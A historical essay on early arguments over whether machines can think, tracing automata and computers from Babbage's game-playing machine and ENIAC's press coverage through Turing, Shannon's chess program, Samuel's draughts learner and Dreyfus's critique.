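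First he asked people of every class and age whether such games required human reason. Almost all said yes, and some added that otherwise an automaton could play them. A few who knew a good deal of mathematics allowed that a machine might be capable of it in principle, but "most stoutly denied" that anyone could build one, because even simple games involve so many combinations.

Babbage does not say how many people he asked or how he worded the question, so his account is an anecdote, not a survey. It is still valuable as a record of what people thought before a machine could play. Some argued that games need reason because no automaton can play them. A working automaton would remove their grounds for thinking so, though it would not prove that games can be played without reason.

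Babbage then argued that "every game of skill is susceptible of being played by an automaton". If a machine can find the right move in any position, it can also find the right move after any reply by its opponent, so it will win whenever a win is possible. This reduces the problem to finding the best move in a single position. The argument answers Poe directly, although Babbage does not name him, because the opponent's freedom only affects which position comes next. It works for games like chess, in which both players see the whole position and chance plays no part.

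To find the best move, the machine would go through seven questions:

1. Is the position possible under the rules?
2. If so, has the machine already lost?
3. If not, has it already won?
4. If not, can it win with its next move? If so, it makes that move.
5. If not, could the opponent win if it were his turn?
6. If so, the machine must stop him if it can.
7. If there is no such threat, can the machine make a move that would leave it with two different ways of winning on the following turn?

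If none of these produces a move, the machine has to look three or more moves ahead.

Here is an invented position in noughts and crosses, with the empty squares numbered. The machine plays crosses and it is its turn.

| X | O | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | O |

The position is legal and neither side has won. Neither the machine nor its opponent could complete a line on the next move, so the first six questions do not determine the machine's move. On question 7, a cross in square 4 threatens to complete lines at both 6 and 7. The opponent can block only one, so the machine will win. A cross in square 7 works equally well because it threatens both 3 and 4.

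Babbage had not expected this difficulty. Nothing in the game favours either move, and unless he provided for the case, the machine would try to make both. He solved the problem by having it count the games it had won since it was built. If the number was even, it would take the first course, and if odd, the second. With three equally good moves, it would divide the number by three and choose by the remainder, 0, 1 or 2. In the example, if square 4 was the first course, the machine would play there after 12 wins and on square 7 after 13. Babbage remarked that a spectator might watch for a long time before discovering the principle.

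Babbage's answer to the mathematicians was weaker. He assumed that the longest game of chess would have a hundred moves on each side, and found that the combinations available in the Analytical Engine "enormously surpassed" the number required. He seems to have meant that the engine's wheels could be set in more ways than a game could go, which is plausible. If a player has about 30 legal moves each turn, there are 30²⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁹⁵, ways to play 200 moves, and 300 wheels with ten positions each have 10³⁰⁰ possible settings. But having enough settings to represent every game doesn't give a machine enough time to examine them. Noughts and crosses doesn't have this problem, because its nine squares can each be empty, nought or cross, which allows at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Babbage had shown that a chess machine was possible in principle, but he left the problem of searching the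 game tree, all the positions that can follow from a given one, to twentieth-century programmers.

Charles Babbage sketched a noughts-and-crosses machine with figures of two children, a cock that crowed for the winner and a lamb that bleated for the loser. He hoped that ticket sales would pay for the Analytical Engine. He learned, however, that a machine for composing Latin verses and a talking machine had both lost money, and that the most profitable exhibition for years had been the dwarf General Tom Thumb. He gave up the plan because it would have taken too much of his time.

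### The Spectator and the tie-break

*The Metaphysics of an Automaton*, a review of the book published in The Spectator on 16 July 1864, accepted that automata could in principle play any game of skill, unlike most of the people Babbage had questioned. It also called the machine superior to the human intellect at carrying out necessary laws, meaning steps that follow strictly from one another. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic still makes mistakes, whereas Babbage's engine would detect a wrong logarithm handed to it by an attendant, ring a bell and stop.

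The reviewer first considered consciousness as the difference between people and machines, but found it insufficient because people do much of their thinking without being aware of it. If a person's intellect works unconsciously, the reviewer argued, even the sharpest metaphysician might be unable to tell it apart from a machine's. Tie-breaking seemed a more promising difference. Faced with two equally good moves, a person picks one, but the automaton is "a lost creature" until somebody gives it an arbitrary rule. The reviewer concluded that freedom begins where necessary law ends, and that consciousness comes with freedom because choosing between alternatives requires consciousness.

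Babbage's rule does not support this. It shows that a machine needs some way to settle a tie and that a counter is enough, but not how people settle one. Somebody who reaches for one of two identical cups may be following a habit or taking the nearer one, without consciously choosing. The reviewer also gave a counterexample. As a boy, Babbage had doubted what the Bible taught and decided to believe it if he found a certain door open. The reviewer replied that the boy had at least chosen his own sign, while Babbage had chosen the automaton's. This is a better distinction, and close to Ada Lovelace's point that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, but it concerns who makes the rule rather than whether people can choose without one.

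It is also odd to look for human superiority in a tie, because the two moves are by definition equally good. The reviewer now distinguished humans from machines by a certain kind of inner life rather than by how well they played, so a machine could not meet the new standard by playing better. No such automaton existed in 1864, so a written argument alone had persuaded the reviewer to give up games as a marker of human superiority.

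### Torres Quevedo's rook and king

The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that actually played a chess endgame, with a king and rook against a human opponent's lone king. History of Information's *Torres y Quevedo Invents El Ajedrecista, the First Decision-Making Automaton* dates it to 1912, and IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo* dates it to 1911. Electrical contacts sensed where the pieces stood, and a mechanical arm moved the machine's pieces.

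A short routine wins this ending. The rook confines the lone king to one side of the board by occupying a row it cannot cross. If the lone king comes close enough to attack the rook, the rook moves to the far end of the same row. The attacker's king then approaches until the two kings face each other with one empty square between them, and the rook gives check along the lone king's row, forcing it back one row. Repeating this drives the lone king to the edge of the board, where the next such check is mate. If the kings are not quite opposite each other when the attacker needs them to be, he can make a waiting move with the rook. Each decision depends only on where the three pieces stand, so an engineer can build the routine into electrical circuits as fixed rules.

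The machine won from any starting position, though not always in the fewest moves. A good player also wins this ending every time, and often faster, so the machine was reliable but not superhuman. It did refute Poe's argument, because it could reply to any legal move its opponent made. The Turk had also played only endings at its afternoon shows in London, from positions set up in advance, and had always won.

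In November 1915 *Scientific American* described the machine under a headline saying that Torres Quevedo "Would Substitute Machinery for the Human Mind". The article itself, however, said that nobody claimed the machine could think. It reported Torres Quevedo's view that people needed a clearer idea of where thought is "really necessary", because automata could do much of what they usually put down to thinking.

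Torres Quevedo had set out the reasoning behind this in his *Essays on Automatics*, which Garrido (2003) quotes at length in *El autómata con discernimiento de Torres Quevedo*. He wanted automata with "discernment", which would use instruments as senses and choose each action based on their current and sometimes earlier readings. He also answered René Descartes, who had accepted that an automaton might utter words but denied that it could converse sensibly. Torres Quevedo imagined a machine with thousands or millions of switches, each with one position for every letter and sign. Any question spelled out on them would trigger a phonograph recording of the answer. He wrote that Descartes had wrongly supposed that the automaton would have to reason for itself, when its builder would have done the thinking beforehand.

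He admitted that preparing all the answers would not be easy, but he understated the difficulty. Thirty signs can form about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of just 20 characters, though most are gibberish. The rook ending is different because a few rules cover every position, so the builder does not have to prepare a reply to each one. His machine therefore showed that people had overestimated how much thought that ending requires. It did not settle how much thought the rest of chess requires, since in 1915 nobody could write such rules for a full game.

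## ENIAC and the "giant brain", 1946–1952

In February 1946 the US Army presented ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer. Newspapers across the country called it a brain, even though it did only arithmetic and calculation had already lost much of its standing as a mark of intellect by the 1890s. John Mauchly, a physicist, and J. Presper Eckert, an engineer, had built it at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. It filled a large room and contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes, the glass valves also used in radios of the time.

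### A shell's path in small steps

Gunners aimed with the help of a firing table, a booklet that gave the right angle for each distance. To make one, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, had to calculate two to four thousand shell paths for each pairing of gun and projectile, according to C. Dianne Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*. The equations appear in a history of the laboratory's methods by Bullynck (2015), *Programming men and machines*:

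d²x/dt² = −F · dx/dt

d²y/dt² = −F · dy/dt − g

Here x is the distance travelled, y the height, t the time and g the pull of gravity. F measures how strongly the air slows the shell and equals G(v) × H(y) / C, where G depends on the shell's speed v, H allows for thinner air higher up, and C depends on the shell's shape. Officers had measured G by firing guns, so no simple formula existed for it. F also keeps changing as the shell slows and climbs.

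The solution is to treat F as constant for a very short time. Suppose a shell is moving forward at 500 metres per second and upward at 300, and F is 0.05 per second. The air reduces the forward speed by 0.05 × 500 = 25 metres per second every second. Air and gravity together reduce the upward speed by 15 + 9.8 = 24.8 metres per second every second. After a tenth of a second, the shell is moving forward at 497.5 metres per second and upward at about 297.5, and has travelled about 50 metres forward and 30 up. The computer then finds F for the new speed and height and takes the next step, continuing until the height returns to zero. The Army's method also repeated each step with better estimates until the figures stopped changing.

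A 1921 Army manual had already turned this into clerical work. It specified which table to open, which logarithms to add and which form to fill in, much as Prony's algebraicists had done for their workers.

ENIAC did the same arithmetic electronically. It held twenty ten-digit numbers, using a ring of ten electronic switches for each digit. To add 7, it sent seven pulses, each of which moved the ring forward one place. When a ring passed 9, it carried by sending a pulse to the next ring. An addition took 1/5,000 of a second and a multiplication about 1/360.

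*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) compares how long a person and ENIAC took to calculate the trajectory of a shell that flies for 60 seconds. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours and ENIAC needed 30 seconds, so ENIAC was about 2,400 times as fast. Kathleen McNulty, one of the human computers, recalled about fifteen multiplications for every tenth of a second of flight, or 9,000 for the whole flight. These would have taken ENIAC about 25 seconds, which is roughly consistent with Weik's figure.

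The time for calculating by hand is less certain. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours instead of 20, which lowers the ratio to 1,440. Arthur Burks, who demonstrated ENIAC to the press, remembered that calculating a 30-second flight took three days by hand and 20 seconds by machine. If a day means eight hours' work, his ratio is 4,320.

### What the 2,400 leaves out

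ENIAC had no stored program at first. To give it a new problem, people set switches and plugged in cables by hand, and Weik says the set-up and checking took weeks. The War Department told the press in *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946) that this work took "a small amount of time".

How much this matters depends on the number of paths. The table below assumes two 40-hour weeks of set-up, Weik's running times and a firing table of 3,000 paths.

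| | One path | 3,000 paths |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a desk calculator | 20 hours | 60,000 hours |
| 100 people with desk calculators | 20 hours | 600 hours |
| ENIAC, running time only | 30 seconds | 25 hours |
| ENIAC, with set-up | 80 hours | 105 hours |

One person could have calculated a single path before the staff finished plugging in ENIAC's cables. For a whole firing table, ENIAC was about 570 times as fast as one person but less than six times as fast as 100 people, roughly the number the laboratory trained at the start of the war. That was still a large gain for an army short of firing tables.

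People also had to choose the equations and break them into steps. Staff at Aberdeen wrote in a 1949 report, quoted by Bullynck, that "the method of solution must be devised by the problem preparer". Much of that preparation fell to six women the Army picked from its human computers: McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Elizabeth Snyder, Ruth Lichterman and Marlyn Wescoff. Jennings describes their work in a memoir that Fritz printed in *The Women of ENIAC*. They had no manual, so they worked out how to program the machine from its diagrams and from conversations with the engineers. Lichterman and Wescoff calculated one path by hand, in the exact order ENIAC would follow, so that the team could check the machine step by step.

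The night before the public demonstration, the program worked except that it kept calculating after the shell had hit the ground, an error ENIAC could not detect. Snyder found the cause overnight and fixed it the next morning by flipping one switch.

### The announcement

The Army showed ENIAC to reporters on 1 February 1946 and dedicated it on 15 February. (Martin dates the press conference to Saturday 14 February, but that day was a Thursday.) Burks told the reporters that he was about to add 5,000 numbers and pressed a button, and ENIAC finished before they looked up. It then calculated a shell's path in less time than the shell would have taken to land.

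In its main press release, the War Department (1946) called ENIAC a "mathematical robot", 1,000 times faster than the best earlier general-purpose calculator. The department also wrote that the machine "cannot do creative thinking" and that mathematicians, physicists and engineers would be needed more than ever to set up its work. The release named Mauchly, Eckert and several officers, but none of the six women who had just been doing that work. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* argues that the engineers presented ENIAC as autonomous and intelligent to show off American power, and in doing so hid the human labour. The release supports only the claim about labour, because the department explicitly denied that the machine could think.

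Many newspapers used the word "brain" for ENIAC, though neither of these releases contains it. Time called the machine the "latest and greatest mechanical brain", then explained, under the heading "No Mystery", that it only repeated simple sums very quickly.

The newspapers also simplified the War Department's most striking figure for ENIAC's speed. ENIAC's first problem, a test of a design for the hydrogen bomb, would have taken trained human computers an estimated 100 person-years. The release said that ENIAC had finished in two weeks, with two hours spent computing and the rest spent checking results and details of operation. The Baltimore Sun's headline was "100-Year Problem Done in 2 Hours". At 2,000 working hours a year, the headline's figures make ENIAC 100,000 times as fast as one person, while counting the full two working weeks makes it about 2,500 times as fast. Neither comparison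 includes the labor of the staff who ran the machine, and nobody had done the problem by hand.

### Martin's study of the headlines

Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947 that survive in the records of a later court case. She focused on the headlines because research on the press suggested that they influence readers more than the articles' details. She sorted the nouns into brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the qualities into fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. One Philadelphia paper announced that a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" thought "Faster than Einstein", and another told schoolchildren to tear up their books.

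She does not say how many headlines fell into each group. Of the 36 she lists as examples, nine call the machine a brain and eleven describe it as a calculator or computer. She chose them as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for all the articles she studied, but the coverage was more mixed than her best-known examples suggest. The New Zealand Press Association's *Mathematical Marvel* covered the announcement without mentioning brains.

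Martin also claims that the headlines shaped public beliefs about computers for decades. She cites surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which a significant number of people still agreed that computers can think like human beings or that there is no limit to what they can do. She suggests that such beliefs raised false hopes and may have slowed the acceptance of computers at work.

The surveys show that the beliefs existed, but not that the headlines caused them. The first survey was taken seventeen years after the announcement, when people had also seen films, advertisements and real computers, and Martin has no survey from before 1946 for comparison. She cites research that treats the press as a contributing rather than primary cause of attitudes. She also credits the announcement with changing the meaning of "computer" from a person to a machine, but the engineer George Stibitz was already reserving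 the word for machines in a February 1945 report.

Mauchly tried to correct the exaggerations. A pupil at a Mennonite school in Pennsylvania wrote to him about doing an algebra problem on a computer, and he replied in October 1946 that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". He explained that a person had to do the algebra first, so faster machines would make mathematical training more necessary.

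### Hartree's protest, and an abacus in Tokyo

The word "brain" caused a public dispute in Britain that autumn. The Press's *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946) reported that Admiral Lord Mountbatten told a dinner of radio engineers that a machine could solve in four seconds a missile problem that took a mathematician ten days. Assuming eight-hour days, the machine would be 72,000 times as fast, a ratio thirty times Weik's. Mountbatten added that newer machines would exercise choice and judgment, which he called "hitherto human prerogatives".

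On 1 November The Times ran a story on ENIAC under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Douglas Hartree, a British physicist, objected in a letter, which the paper printed under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". Hartree had spent fifteen years on calculations of atomic structure, which the War Department had cited as an example of the drudgery ENIAC would end, and he had since used the machine himself. In *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949) he quoted Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and applied it to the new computers.

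Alan Turing, who was designing a computer called the ACE for the National Physical Laboratory, did not share Hartree's view. He wrote that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. In a newspaper quotation from that November, the speaker warns that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Martin attributes the quotation to Turing, but it is almost certainly Hartree's. Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, contrasts it with Turing's plea to give machines "fair play". Turing did not dispute Hartree's description of what the machines of 1946 could do, but he was thinking about what later programs might do on machines of the same kind.

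The Tokyo contest, in which Matsuzaki's abacus beat Private Wood's electric calculator, took place that same November. Wood used the same sort of machine as the person in Weik's comparison. The contest does not contradict the claims for ENIAC, because the tasks were different. Matsuzaki added fifty numbers in 76 seconds. ENIAC could have added them in a hundredth of a second once they were loaded, but punching them onto cards first might well have taken longer than Matsuzaki's whole calculation. Calculating a shell's path requires only a few starting figures, then thousands of operations on the machine's own results, so punching adds little time. The calculation also consists largely of multiplication, the one event that Wood won.

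### Jefferson's sonnet

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester, gave a lecture in London that he published as *The mind of mechanical man*. He said that nobody could agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. He added that a machine could easily be built to signal a feeling without having it.

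Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet and that it do so because of something it felt. An observer can check whether a machine has written a sonnet, and Jefferson deserves credit for naming that test before any machine could pass it. Whether the machine felt anything is much harder to check, and he did not say what would count as evidence. When a reporter from The Times asked Turing for a reply, Turing said he did not think one could even draw the line at sonnets, though the comparison was a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

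Turing argued the matter with Jefferson, the chemist Michael Polanyi and others at seminars in Manchester that October and December, as Gonçalves (2024) describes in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Jefferson and Polanyi introduced the demand for mastery of language, and that Turing had until then been happy to use chess as a first test. He took up their demand in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed the imitation game, where a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. Most of the paper replies to objections.

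### Turing's replies of 1950

Turing replied to Jefferson that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. People avoid this conclusion, he wrote, by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks why the poem compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replies that "a spring day" would not scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy trick.

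Turing's reply is strong against anyone who demands certainty about a machine's feelings but not about a neighbour's. It is weaker against a critic who says he has reason to credit other people with feelings, but not a machine, because other people have brains and bodies like his own. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think the mystery had to be solved before deciding whether machines can think.

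In answer to Lovelace's objection, Turing agreed with Hartree that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to expect originality, but said that this did not settle what later machines could do. If the objection was that a machine can never do anything really new, he asked who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from what others had taught them. If it was that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) objects that such surprises reflect on Turing, not the machine.

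Turing had expected this, and said that it led back to the argument about consciousness. His better point was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences. Someone can write every instruction in a program and still have no idea what it will produce. This weakens the step from "we ordered it" to "it told us nothing new", but it does not show that the result was the machine's own achievement. For that, Turing looked to machines that would learn, so that their teachers would often not know what was going on inside them.

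Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, making mistakes and doing something really new. He wrote that people rarely gave reasons, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else. Many of those limits came from the machines' very small storage.

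He then discussed some of the items individually. Somebody could probably make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, he wrote, but it would be idiotic to try. On making mistakes, he distinguished errors of functioning, such as a burnt-out valve, from errors of conclusion, such as printing a false sentence. A machine in perfect order can still make errors of conclusion, for instance by drawing a general rule from too few examples, as people do. He also argued that a program that works on its own instructions to improve them is, in one sense, the subject of its own thought.

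These replies show that the list proved much less than the people who compiled it supposed, but they do not show that machines would do everything on it. A machine could pass some of the tests, such as learning from experience. Others, such as enjoying strawberries, depended on inner experience and raised Jefferson's difficulty again. A few critics settled the matter by definition, so that no achievement by a machine could answer them. One participant in the seminars quoted the Oxford dictionary, which contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will".

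In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, Turing said it was "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains, a term Hartree had rejected. He argued that if a brain is a sort of machine, a digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program could imitate it. His conclusion depends on the premise that the brain is a sort of machine, which critics such as Jefferson did not accept.

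### *Giant Brains* and an election night

Edmund Berkeley, an American who had worked in insurance and on the Navy's wartime computers, had already defended the word in *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), a popular book on ENIAC and its rivals. He argued that a machine can handle information, calculate, conclude and choose, and can therefore think. This is a low standard. Even Simon, the tiny machine that the book explains first, meets it, and Berkeley had designed Simon to work with only the numbers 0 to 3. Berkeley accepted this and listed what machines still could not do, including thinking intuitively, making bright guesses and interpreting complicated situations around them. He wrote that a fox could do all of these things, but he expected machines to manage most of them eventually.

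Three years later, millions of television viewers could compare machine and human judgment for themselves. On 4 November 1952 the American network CBS used UNIVAC, Eckert and Mauchly's commercial computer, to forecast the presidential election between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. Opinion polls had pointed to a close race. The mathematician Max Woodbury had written a method that compared early returns with voting patterns from past elections. With about 3.4 million votes counted, roughly one in eighteen of the final total, UNIVAC forecast 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson, with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of an Eisenhower win.

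Viewers did not hear this because the staff of Remington Rand, UNIVAC's maker, thought it must be wrong and adjusted the method until it gave a closer race. CBS announced odds of 8 to 7 for Eisenhower, who won by 442 electoral votes to 89. Later that night Arthur Draper of Remington Rand admitted on air that they should have had the nerve to believe the machine.

| | UNIVAC's first forecast | Result |
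|---|---|---|
| Electoral votes, Eisenhower | 438 | 442 |
| Electoral votes, Stevenson | 93 | 89 |
| Popular vote, Eisenhower | 32.9 million | 34.1 million |
| Popular vote, Stevenson | 19.0 million | 27.4 million |

The forecast was less accurate than the electoral votes suggest. It put Stevenson more than eight million votes too low and gave Eisenhower 63% of the two-party vote, when he received about 55%. The error hardly showed in the electoral votes because a candidate normally wins all of a state's votes however narrow his margin. The forecast also covered only one election, and anyone with enough time could have worked out the same answer by hand using Woodbury's method. UNIVAC's contribution was to finish while the votes were still coming in. It printed a message above the figures that began "It's awfully early, but I'll go out on a limb," but someone had put those words into the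 program beforehand.

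## Chess as the chosen test of thinking, 1948–1978

Before Alan Turing settled on conversation as a test for machines he had been content with chess, and several other people who worked on the first computers chose it too. In October 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States, finished a description of how a computer could play the whole game, not just an ending like the one Torres Quevedo's machine played. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave four reasons for starting with this problem:

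1. The rules and the goal, checkmate, are exact.
2. The game is neither trivially simple nor hopelessly difficult.
3. People generally think that playing it well requires thinking, so a solution would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".
4. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer.

Shannon published this dilemma before any computer could play a full game. Restricting the concept of thinking would be reasonable if a program played well by a method that nobody would call thinking, so it mattered how the program chose its moves. Shannon did not specify how well it had to play, hoping only for "a tolerably good game". In a popular article, *A Chess-Playing Machine*, he wrote that games against people would give a clear measure of the machine's ability.

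### How a program chooses a move

In principle, a machine could follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. According to Dr. Dobb's, this is more than the number of atoms in the known universe. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need about 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰", which is true but far below this figure.) Storing the right move for every position would not help either, because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions.

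The machine therefore has to stop early and estimate who stands better. Shannon's evaluation function, a rule that turns a position into a number, was

f = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

Each letter stands for the number White has minus the number Black has. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are three kinds of weak pawn, and M is the number of legal moves. A positive total favours White. Shannon called the last two weights his own rough estimates, and gave the king 200 points so that losing it would outweigh everything else.

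In this invented example, the two sides have equal pieces, a black bishop is attacking an undefended white knight, and White is considering three moves. The table below counts only the pieces.

| White's move | Black takes the queen | Black takes the knight | Black takes nothing | Worst result for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a defended pawn | −8 | −2 | +1 | −8 |
| Pawn moves to guard the knight | not possible | −3 | 0 | −3 |
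| Knight moves to safety | not possible | not possible | 0 | 0 |

A program that looked only at its own move would take the pawn, because that puts it one point ahead. A program that also looks at the replies gives each move the lowest number among Black's replies, on the assumption that Black will choose that reply, and then picks the move with the highest number. Here this rule, called minimax, leads it to move the knight. To look further ahead, the program applies the rule repeatedly, working back from the end of each line of play to the present position.

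The example also contains a mistake, because guarding the knight is a good move. If the bishop takes the knight, the pawn takes the bishop and the sides are level again. The program scored the position halfway through the exchange, before the recapture. Shannon proposed applying the evaluation function only to quiet positions, in which no capture or check is pending.

Shannon described two strategies. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side involves about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a million positions a second. The program would also stop in the middle of exchanges. A type B program considers only plausible moves and follows checks, captures and threats until the position is quiet. He based type B on the work of Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who had asked chess masters to think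 aloud. In one case the master considered 44 positions. A type B program may reject a brilliant sacrifice because it looks like a blunder.

Shannon and the early programmers preferred type B, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, but in the 1970s faster computers and more efficient searching made type A stronger. Part of the gain came from skipping replies that cannot change the choice of move. Once the program in the example has calculated that moving the knight scores 0 and that taking the pawn loses the queen, it can skip Black's other replies to the pawn capture.

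Shannon compared his machine to a beginner with "tremendous energy and accuracy for calculation" but no experience, and did not expect it to play like a master. He advised designers to suit the program to the computer instead of copying people. He also noted that the designer could in principle work out every move the program would make, yet the machine might well play better than its designer if both had equal time for each move. This bears on Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what it is instructed to do, since such a machine could still beat the person who wrote its instructions.

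### The core of intellect and four predictions

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, expected more from chess than Shannon did. In 1958 they wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. A history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, explains that early researchers believed a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these principles in chess and then apply them elsewhere. The same history raises the difficulty that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess. Alfred Binet had found much the same about prodigies of mental arithmetic in the 1890s.

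The argument also depends on the program playing as people do. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to write such a program using heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of moves to consider. If it had become a strong player, they could fairly have claimed to have learned something about human thought. A champion program that examined millions of positions would have played as skilfully as Shannon hoped, but it would not have answered their question about the intellect.

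On 14 November 1957, Simon said at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create, and he made four predictions for the following ten years. He wrote the speech with Newell, and the text appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

| Prediction, due by November 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | No program was near master strength in 1967. Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
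| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No computer had done so by 1967 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers had generated music by 1967, but none that critics generally rated so highly |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Some psychologists adopted such models, but most theories took other forms |

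All four predictions missed their date. The chess prediction was still good in that it named the task, the human standard and the deadline, so anyone could see when it had failed. The music prediction was less clear, since critics disagree about human composers too. A strong player quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled laughing at the chess prediction because "I knew too much about chess".

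Some of Simon's optimism has been exaggerated in later accounts. People often quote his 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including jobs that depend on dealing with others face to face. No such qualification applies to his chess forecast, which gave a date that was wrong by thirty years.

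### Samuel's draughts program

Shannon had admitted that his machine would not learn from its mistakes, and suggested a second program that would adjust the weights in the evaluation function according to results. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made a version of this idea work for draughts in the 1950s.

His program learned in two ways. One was to save positions it had met, along with the scores its search had given them. When a later search ended at a saved position, the program used the stored score. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a position whose score came from another three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead.

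The other way was to change its evaluation function, a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. The program scored a position directly, then again by looking ahead. If the direct score was +2 and the look-ahead score was +5, the direct score was too low, so the program increased the weights of the features that had favoured its own side and reduced the weights of those that had counted against it. Samuel kept the weight for being ahead in pieces fixed, because otherwise the two scores could have come to agree without the play improving.

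Samuel ran the learning version of his program against a copy whose weights stayed the same. When the learning version won, the copy received its weights, and if it lost several games, the program drastically changed its most important term to avoid getting stuck. In 1959 Samuel reported that, with eight or ten hours of machine play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. He was not a strong player, so the standard was modest, but he had shown that a program could improve without anyone giving it the right weights.

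In the summer of 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, in a single game. The published account called him a former state champion and one of the country's best players, and quoted him as saying that no human had given him such a contest in the endgame since 1954. In the *Fortune* feature *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) used Samuel and his program to illustrate the old fear of machines overpowering their makers.

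Samuel's program had beaten Nealey, a good amateur, in one game, but many people came away with the impression that computers had mastered draughts. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote a much stronger draughts program, found that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966. Nealey won a six-game rematch, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight.

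### Dreyfus's critique

The most substantial attack on this optimism came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) argued that AI kept succeeding early on simple tasks and then stalling, and chess was one of its main examples. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board. A later program by Alex Bernstein played on a full board, and the one by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before the deadline in Simon's prediction. This was slightly harsh, since he had also quoted a judgment that Bernstein's program played two "passable amateur games".

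Dreyfus argued that chess players rely on more than search. He examined a transcript in which a player thinking aloud begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended," and then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the deliberate analysis "counting out". In his view, the player does not find the undefended piece, a rook, by checking the pieces one by one, even unconsciously. If a fast and accurate unconscious search had found the rook, he reasoned, the player would have had no reason to switch to a slow, awkward conscious one. Dreyfus proposed instead that the whole board affects what stands out, just as people are vaguely aware of a ticking clock and notice when it stops.

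He also argued that nobody could write adequate rules for noticing. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, whether a capture allows mate, and other facts, some of which depend on which pieces are in danger. A complete definition of danger would therefore be circular, and a crude one would make the program play crudely. People avoid this problem by making "danger" only as precise as the situation requires.

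Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four groups and put chess in a group that digital computers could handle only to a small extent. He put draughts in an easier group because a program could calculate enough of it. He concluded that "the boundary is near", and that major progress on the harder groups would require a different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only example.

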